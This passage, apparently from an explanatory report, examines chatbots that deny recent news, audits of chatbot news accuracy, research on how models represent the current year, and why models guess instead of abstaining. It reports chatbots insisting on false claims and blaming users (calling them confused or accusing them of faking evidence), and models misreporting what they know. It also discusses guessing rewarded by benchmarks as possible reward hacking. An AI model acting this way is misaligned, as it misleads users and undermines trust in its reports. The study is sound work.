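ChatGPT also said that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can delegate a question to a more powerful one but had not done so here. Husk asked why an objection from the user wouldn't make it delegate, and the employee called this a "good point".

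The reply suggests the same weakness as in the Maduro test. In both cases the product had access to something better, a web search or a stronger model, and did not use it. A user's objection is an obvious sign that a second check is worthwhile, but it did not prompt one in Husk's conversation. Landymore calls the exchange an attempt at gaslighting. In the quoted replies, ChatGPT repeatedly insisted that it was right, but it never told Husk that he was confused or dishonest.

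### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The best-known figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published that October by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own material where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context.

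Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, though not always a false claim. The most common were sourcing problems, such as giving no source or one that did not support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers and Perplexity in 30%, but all four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22%.

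The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common errors, but they don't count it separately. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope in late May, more than a month after his death. Copilot even gave the date of his death in the same answer. As in the Bing conversation, Copilot had the fact it needed and failed to use it.

The graders also did not score confidence, though the study discusses it at length. Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added, the chatbots refused to answer only 17, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The low refusal rate is a concern because many of the answers were wrong.

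One example in the study closely resembles the Maduro answers. Broadcasters in Finland and Portugal asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster a similar answer, with a list of "possible reasons for your confusion". Getting similar answers in two languages makes a fluke less likely, but two answers are too few to estimate how often this happens.

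There is some evidence of improvement. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so this drop could easily be due to chance.

A Polish replication got almost the same averages as the larger study. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that her employer, the readership-research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, put 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It found a significant issue in 46% of the answers and serious accuracy problems in 19%. But accuracy problems ranged from 8% for Perplexity to 32% for ChatGPT, whereas the larger study had found hardly any difference between them. The Polish company also used specialist and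 women's magazines, on which the chatbots did worse than on national newspapers.

### How many wrong answers carry a warning

The Tow Center measured confidence, but on a narrower task. In February 2025 its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The researchers graded the results of the 1,600 queries by hand on whether the article, publisher and address were correct, with separate labels for incomplete answers, missing answers and cases where the publisher had blocked the tool.

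Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, never declined to answer, and signalled doubt in only 15 responses. At least 119 of its 134 wrong answers, or 89%, therefore came without a warning.

Microsoft's Copilot was the exception, since it declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

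These figures don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong. People rarely ask a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt, and the researchers counted an answer as partly incorrect if it named the right article but gave a broken link. They also ran each query only once and warn that repeating it would probably give different outputs.

### Audits from 2026

The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news. Other organisations have run newer tests.

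To avoid relying on single runs, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026). If the researchers missed no day, they collected 7,700 answers. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation.

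The same chatbot could answer a question correctly one day and wrongly on another. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models correctly named the women's European title of 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly allowance for asylum seekers that the government had replaced in June 2025. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. TRT Haber gives no overall share for either kind of error.

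The closest thing to a recent rate of outdated answers comes from a study of the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes the study, which tested seven AI products with real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or a required step. Across all topics, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

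Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their testing through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. This concern is reasonable, since Anthropic's published system prompts do not apply there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

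Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, got a far higher figure for the same elections. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the answers Forum AI collected from eight models contained a factual error. The news agency AFP, which released the figure, didn't say how many questions were asked or how the answers were graded. Until Forum AI's method is clear, the 5.1% figure is more useful, though it also depends on what the graders counted as a clear error.

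Chatbots do better against known falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

New falsehoods are harder for chatbots to catch than ones that fact-checkers have already debunked. According to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, in late October 2026 three AI products repeated an unfounded accusation from a video about a Texas candidate. Once fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the products cited them instead. Developers can't fix the denials simply by making models accept surprising reports more readily, because a chatbot that accepted every such report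 would have been right about Maduro but would also have repeated the accusation in this video.

### Insistence is mostly unmeasured

The EBU and BBC study and the Tow Center's test graded answers to single questions, without follow-up objections. The published accounts of the Full Fact and election studies mention no such objections either. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list an over-confident tone and sycophancy among the errors a chatbot can make, but not persistence in a wrong answer.

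In one test that did involve pressure, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute, found that leading chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about vote-rigging even when users repeatedly pressed them, UA.News reports. The chatbots were right to hold their position, because it was true. An audit of insistence would also have to present chatbots with good evidence against their wrong answers and count how often they give way. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a chatbot is responding to evidence or would keep its answer regardless.

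The table below compares the individual cases. "Not tested" means that nobody is reported to have offered the chatbot evidence against its answer.

| Case and error | Search available | Insisted | Blamed the user | Conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, November 2025: denied that the year was 2025 | Off at first, then on | Yes | Yes, accused him of faking evidence | Yes, once search was on |
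| Gemini 3, February 2026: treated real news as fiction in its traces | Yes, and used | Not tested | No | Final answers were mostly right |
| ChatGPT, 3 January 2026: denied Maduro's capture | Yes, but apparently not used | Not tested | Yes, suggested confusion | Not in that exchange; right when others asked later |
| Perplexity, 3 January 2026: denied Maduro's capture | Yes, but it may have used old data | Not tested | Yes, suggested misinformation | Not reported |
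| ChatGPT, April 2026: denied Maduro's capture | Not reported | Yes | Yes, called the user's sources unreliable | Partly, in May |
| ChatGPT, April 2026: denied that Mamdani was mayor | Not reported | Yes | Yes, said he was confused | Yes, then repeated the error |
| Google AI Overview, January 2026: said that 2027 was not next year | Yes | Not tested | No | No |
| ChatGPT and Claude, January 2026: said that 2027 was not next year | Not reported | No | No | Yes, in the same reply |
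| ChatGPT voice mode, September 2026: counted three e's in "seventeen" | Not reported; a stronger model was available but not used | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini, mid-2025: denied that astronauts had been stuck in space | Not reported; the Portuguese reply cited no sources | Not tested | Yes, suggested confusion | Not reported |

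## Experiments on which year a model takes it to be

Bing's chatbot gave the correct date but still treated a film from two months earlier as a future release. Outsiders could not examine the model behind it, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it repeatedly. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford gave such models the same short prompts for hundreds of years, measured the probability of each next word, and then tried to change the results. Their August 2026 paper distinguishes the year a model states from the year its verb tenses imply. In most of their experiments, changing one left the other roughly unchanged.

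### Two ways to measure the year

To find the year implied by a model's grammar, the researchers gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. "Was" treats 1960 as past, and "will" would treat it as future. The associative year is the first year $y$ for which the past forms together become less probable than the present and future forms:

$$p_y(\text{was}) + p_y(\text{were}) < p_y(\text{is}) + p_y(\text{are}) + p_y(\text{will})$$

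Suppose a model produces the following (invented) probabilities after "In [year] there":

| Year | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 2022 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 2023 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

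The past forms still lead for 2021, 0.53 to 0.40, but trail for 2022, 0.38 to 0.55, so this model's associative year is 2022.

Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present tense for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In each of the 13 models compared, the five verb forms accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average. The switch in tense also appeared with six other openings.

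The declarative year is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers used ten wordings, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most probable answer to each, and averaged the results. They gave base models unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is", since these models only continue text.

The two measures can give different results for the same model. If the invented model's system prompt gives the year as 2023, the model may answer "2023" to all ten questions and still continue "In 2022 there" with "will".

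### Where each year comes from

The associative year comes from pre-training. Across 13 base models with known cutoffs, it differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. Eight models had an associative year before their cutoff year, four matched it, and one was a year late. A version of the test that added the month to the prompt was slightly more accurate on average, but its result for one model was January 2029, five years too late.

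The researchers could trace the effect to particular text because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models. These models are pre-trained in two stages, first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. In samples of the text, the researchers counted which verbs followed "In [year] there". The verbs switched from past to present tense at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. The models' associative years also moved later. For OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, the year rose from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second, and for the larger OLMo 2 7B it rose from 2022 to 2024. Post-training changed these years very little.

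Before post-training, a model hardly has a consistent declarative year. At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 1B's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, it answered 2023 every time, and the average probability it assigned to the year it stated rose from 6% to 60%. The most common year in the example answers was also 2023.

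To test whether the examples had caused this, the researchers repeated the step with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on a single year, but that year was now 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a constant, the year the model stated shifted by almost exactly as much. So practice in answering questions seems to make the model consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

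### What happens inside the model

For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. The researchers searched these lists in OLMo 2 7B for a single direction (a weighted combination of the numbers) that controlled the verb tense. They ran the model on one year, replaced the value along this direction with the value from a run on another year, and checked whether the tense changed to match the second year. They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A randomly chosen direction produced the right tense in only 14% of cases, the same share that needed no change.

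A second experiment set parts of the computation to zero to see which ones mattered. For verb tense, the important parts were in the early layers at the year itself and in the late layers at the final word. For the stated year, the important tokens and layers changed with the wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". Often the most influential token was the first in the prompt, even if it had nothing to do with time.

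The researchers conclude that the model chooses tenses in much the same way as it recalls facts, but has no consistent mechanism for stating the year. The first claim is better supported, because failing to find a common mechanism with four types of prompt in one model doesn't rule one out. But the results make it less surprising that the year the model states and the year its tenses imply can be changed separately.

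### Trying to change both years

In the main experiment, the system prompt gave the current year as each of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. The researchers tested two versions of OLMo 2 1B, one with ordinary post-training and one trained with the line "The current year is 2023" throughout post-training.

The version trained on prompts with the dated line stated the target year exactly in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.7%. The ordinary version, which lacked this training, stated the target year exactly in 50.7% of cases and was off by almost seven years on average. Its associative year matched the target in 1.4% of cases.

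The 1.7% figure makes the associative year look more fixed than it was. It represents six matches out of 351. Because the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, all six must have come from the 12 target years in that range, a success rate of about half. People would be using a model with a 2023 cutoff in some of those years, but never in 1900 or 2250. The date line probably influences tense over a few years, though not reliably.

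The associative year can also match the year in the prompt when the model predicts tenses poorly. The researchers scored these predictions by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct tense for every year from 1900 to 2250. Lower scores are better, and with natural logarithms a model that gave each tense 50% would score 0.69. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the version trained with the dated line had an associative year of exactly 2029 but scored 0.91.

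The researchers repeated the prompting test on nine newer models from two open-weight families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Each model's full name includes its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Stated the target year | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
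| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

None of these models shifted its verb tenses reliably. The Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights show this most clearly. They always stated the target year but almost never adjusted their tenses to it. The other results in the table are less consistent than the OLMo result. In two models the associative year matched more often than the stated year did, and the largest Qwen model adjusted its tenses for more than half of the targets. The largest Gemma model stated the wrong year or none in 70% of cases, although its system prompt gave the right one. Perhaps it rejected implausible years such as 1900, but the percentages alone can't confirm that.

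Changing the post-training data worked no better. The researchers trained eight models on examples with shifted years, with target years between 1988 and 2223. All eight stated the target year or came within a year of it, but the associative year matched the target exactly only in the model trained for 2029. It came within three years in the models trained for 2017 and 2041, and the model trained for 2223 still had an associative year of 2022. The 2041 result is weaker than it looks because that model scored 1.24 on the tense measure.

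The last method, weight editing, changes selected weights directly instead of retraining the model. One technique, designed to rewrite a single fact, moved the declarative year to all eight targets but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Another technique rewrites many associations at once. The researchers used it on pairs of years and tenses, and it brought the associative year within six years of every target and matched five exactly, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. One could presumably apply both edits to the same model, but the researchers don't report trying this.

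### The right date and a film "in the future"

These results suggest how a chatbot could give today's date correctly and still describe a past release as upcoming. The model repeats the date in its context when someone asks for it, but when it writes about December 2022, it uses the tense that its training text made most probable. If Bing's model had an associative year of 2022 or earlier, which would fit the cutoff in its leaked instructions, "will be released" would be the likely continuation. The sentence that put February 2023 before December 2022 would then combine a date from the context with a tense from pre-training.

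This is only a possible explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and nobody has published such a test of Bing's model. Their main test also concerns the verb that follows a year given without context, while the answer to a question about a film depends on what the model has learned about that film.

Two of the researchers' other tests give reason for caution. In one, they named an event without its year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, well after OLMo 2's cutoff, but the models still preferred the past tense, which is the opposite of Bing's mistake. This suggests that the tense depends more on the stated year than on any record of what has already happened. The explanation still fits Bing's reply, which did state the year, but it would fit less well for a chatbot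 that denies an event without mentioning a date.

In the other test, the researchers asked models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer to 25%. The answers were scattered over many years instead of clustering around one, which suggests that no single internal year governs everything a model writes.

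The explanation also covers only the first false claim, not why Bing later abandoned the correct date when the user pointed out the contradiction. Researchers could at least test the explanation of the first claim on open-weight models. They could put the correct date in the prompt, ask about films released shortly before and after each model's associative year, and check whether the errors begin there.

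### Stated and effective cutoffs

The last date in a model's training data is often a poor guide to what the model knows. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues took versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months and looked for the month whose text a model predicted best, which they called the model's effective cutoff for that material. RedPajama-7B's training data ran to June 2023, but its effective cutoff for the Wikipedia articles was June 2019.

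Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. A model may therefore see an article's 2019 wording many times and its latest wording only once or twice.

Van Adrichem and colleagues applied Cheng and colleagues' method to newer models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has data to December 2023, that method gave May 2019, while verb tenses gave 2022. Van Adrichem and colleagues count any distance from the stated cutoff as an error, which puts the older method off by 2.7 years on average and verb tense off by ten months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues were measuring how old a model's version of a particular source is. A gap of several years can be a correct result, since a model can reproduce old versions of the facts even when its use of tense is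 up to date.

### What models know and what they claim to know

In principle, a chatbot could avoid outdated answers by recognising which facts it has learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (30 October 2026) tests whether models can do this, using a benchmark called FinDendro. The benchmark is meant for finance, where people test forecasting models on past events. Such a test is worthless if the model has already learned the outcome. FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

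Each fact goes into three tasks. For inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, they work like this:

1. The model picks the value from four options (3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%).
2. It picks a value together with a claim. Each option appears once with a statement of knowing and once as a guess. One wording asks the model to recall the figure and another asks it to predict it.
3. It gets the prediction wording again, after an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023.

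Many monthly figures barely change, so a model could score well by repeating the previous month's value. The researchers therefore measured knowledge on 1,340 facts where repeating the value fails or where they had corrected the scoring. Random guessing would get about 27% of these right.

GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. These percentages overstate the gap somewhat, because some of the correct answers will have been lucky and the 38% covers all 2,226 facts. If GPT-5 picked at random whenever it didn't know, it would still have to know about 67% of the facts to reach 76%, far more than the 38% it claimed to know. The difference was largest for share prices, where it chose the right value 59% of the time and claimed to know it 5% of the time. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then gave the correct price, 55.51, as a guess.

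Llama 3.3 70B behaved more like the chatbots that deny recent events. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it often claimed to know the answers for another seven quarters, until early 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, so its training data covered those quarters, but it had retained almost none of these figures from them. Two smaller Qwen models did worse, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring 36% and 37%.

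GPT-5, by contrast, denied knowing almost every fact from after its cutoff. A recent model can evidently recognise some limits of its knowledge. But the test made this easy by listing "I do not know" among the options and asking for exact figures. A user who asks where a film is showing doesn't offer that option, and doesn't seem to be asking for an obscure figure.

In the third task, prompting GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date reduced its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%. For GPT-5 and Llama, the date changed how the models described their answers but barely changed the answers themselves. Similarly, the date line changed the year OLMo 2 stated much more than the tenses it used.

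### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, but developers' documentation shows that this doesn't always work. Google's *Get started with Gemini 3* warns that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the smaller models in the family, can get the date wrong and then search for the wrong year. It recommends adding an instruction to use the supplied date in every search query, followed by the words "Remember it is 2025 this year." The page still contained that sentence in November 2026, when copying it would have given the model the wrong year.

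Google also recommends stating the cutoff when search is off and the answer depends on it. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for all Gemini 3 models and directs developers to use search for anything later. By November 2026, search had to cover almost two years.

Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to answer like a well-informed person from May 2026. If the associative year is hard to move, this instruction may work better than a date alone, because the model can write from the standpoint of its training data while treating the user as someone who knows about more recent events. Whether it does is an open question.

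Adding recent facts to the prompt can fix individual errors. Willison reports that Anthropic dropped its line about Donald Trump being president from the prompt for Claude 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026. But the remaining facts have to be constantly updated. Between 30 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic had to revise the prompt's list of its current models because one had a new version. A company can do this for its products and a few prominent facts, but it can hardly do so for every film, election and arrest.

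The wording of a time instruction matters too. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem, getting a model to answer as of an earlier date without using later facts. For example, a description of Twitter as of 2015 shouldn't mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022. Models used more later facts when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Instructions also worked better before the question than after it. A system prompt comes before the question, but one that gives only the date resembles the weaker wording.

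Ding and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 models to judge whether a candidate answer used facts from after a given date and to explain the verdict. The models learned from critiques written by a stronger model. The use of later facts fell by an average of 42 percentage points in the smaller model and 38 in the larger one. So training can teach models to compare facts with a date better than prompts alone can. However, the training dealt with facts that a model already has, whereas a chatbot with an old cutoff lacks facts about later events. Similar training might help it recognise that a question concerns a period it knows nothing about, but Ding and colleagues did not test this.

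Search can supply the missing facts, but it helps only if the product runs a search, the query contains the right year, and the model accepts the results. Gemini's traces and the answers about Maduro show that none of these steps is guaranteed.

Newer pre-training text looks like the most thorough remedy, though developers rarely train a finished model on it. The second stage of OLMo 2's pre-training moved the associative year forward by two years in both models, and newer text can also add new facts, which a date line cannot. Weight editing changes the model's tenses with less compute but adds no knowledge of events. A model edited to treat 2029 as the present would write about 2027 in the past tense without having read anything about that year, and might invent events instead of denying real ones.

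Developers could also train models only on text from before a fixed date, which would at least make the cutoff exact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* includes 11 such models, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. All scored between 25% and 29% on facts from before and after their cutoffs, about the same as guessing. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, so they had learned too few of these facts for the test to show whether a strict cutoff helps a model recognise where its knowledge ends.

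## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation of why models often guess when they could say they do not know. They prove that pre-training leaves a model with some errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that these errors survive post-training because most tests of language models reward guessing. The proof holds if its assumptions do, but the argument about tests also depends on how developers behave.

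### Writing a statement and judging one

The proof links writing statements to deciding whether a finished statement is valid. A base model that does badly at judging validity must also make errors when it writes.

To measure judging, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test. Half of its statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible errors, the model "accepts" a statement when it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The theorem is:

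$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in the model's output, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a rough measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

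A model can misjudge a statement in two ways, and both lead to errors in writing:

- It accepts a false statement. The model then writes this statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the statement makes up only half of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the test. So the model writes such errors at least twice as often as it meets them in the test.
- It rejects a valid statement. If the model is calibrated, it puts about as much probability on rejected statements as the training text does. Each valid one can take up at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, so if there are few valid statements, most of the probability has to go to errors.

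If a person's birthday is missing from the training text and the model cannot abstain, it can do no better than give the one right date and the 364 wrong ones a probability of 1/365 each. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

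A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model would say "I don't know" far more often than its training text contains it, which makes $\delta$ large. Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training should make such a simple improvement.

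The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. That is unrealistic, but false text would presumably make the model worse, so the assumption barely weakens the conclusion. A more important condition is that possible errors far outnumber valid statements. For a yes-or-no question, which has one of each, the bound is at most zero, and Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for multiple choice.

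### Facts that appear once

Because the theorem doesn't specify how many facts a model will be unable to judge, Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection of text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions from the same source would be for people whose birthdays aren't in the collection. A calibrated base model gives birthdays for such people about as often as human writers do, but it has to guess the dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

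The model may correctly remember some of the facts that appear only once in its training data. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

The full bound subtracts several corrections from the share $\text{sr}$ of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else. With $N$ training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

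$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For birthdays and a million examples, the corrections total about 12 percentage points even when $\delta$ is zero, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate of roughly $\text{sr}$, so nobody can raise the bound much.

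This result covers arbitrary facts, where no answer gives any hint about another. Capital cities appear so often in training text that the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references are harder to explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most publications are mentioned in several places, such as CVs and personal web pages, so few should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for making up references. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That may be right, but it means the formula for rare facts doesn't account for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

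### Whether errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues limit their claim to base models. They note that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by combining a database of answers with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination mathematically inevitable. In their main proof, they number all models and all questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. They also use a classic result from computer science, that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop running.

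The disagreement is mostly about abstention. In Mohsin and colleagues' main proof, "I don't know" counts as wrong, like any other answer that differs from the correct one. In their proof about whether programs stop, the model can only answer yes or no. The main proof also defines the correct answers in terms of the models, whereas a film's release date doesn't depend on which models exist. (Their stronger claim, that every model errs on infinitely many questions, rests on a faulty formula that assigns each model only one question, but a better formula would repair it.) Mohsin and colleagues give good reasons to think that no model can answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues agree, but this doesn't mean that a model has to state falsehoods.

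### What a guess is worth

If models can abstain, post-training could teach them to do so when they don't know a fact, but it often fails to. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, as the researchers meant the Production Guild of Great Britain.

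"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes this guessing to the way people grade models. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday.

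Suppose instead that an error costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

$$p - (1-p)L$$

and it beats abstention only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. A tester who wants answers only above 75% confidence should therefore charge 3 points for an error. The same 30% guess is now worth $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which doesn't match its own formula. The Nature version has 3.)

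| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Value of a guess at 30% | Value of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess can still earn points that "I don't know" would not.

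Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school exams have used. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise abstain. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this, because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucination. They concede that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

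### From test scores to behaviour

A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, so benchmarks can encourage guessing only if developers choose their data and training methods partly by the scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this, which is plausible. Raters may also encourage guessing during post-training if they like confident answers. But Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from the pursuit of scores.

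*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two things that contribute to guessing, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. The paper's design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but an honest answer looks different, so a difference in the model's behaviour would have to come from something other than ability.

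There is better evidence that rewards can change how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which "I don't know" earned part of the reward for a correct answer. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that developers could train models to guess less, though not that leaderboards are the reason they haven't.

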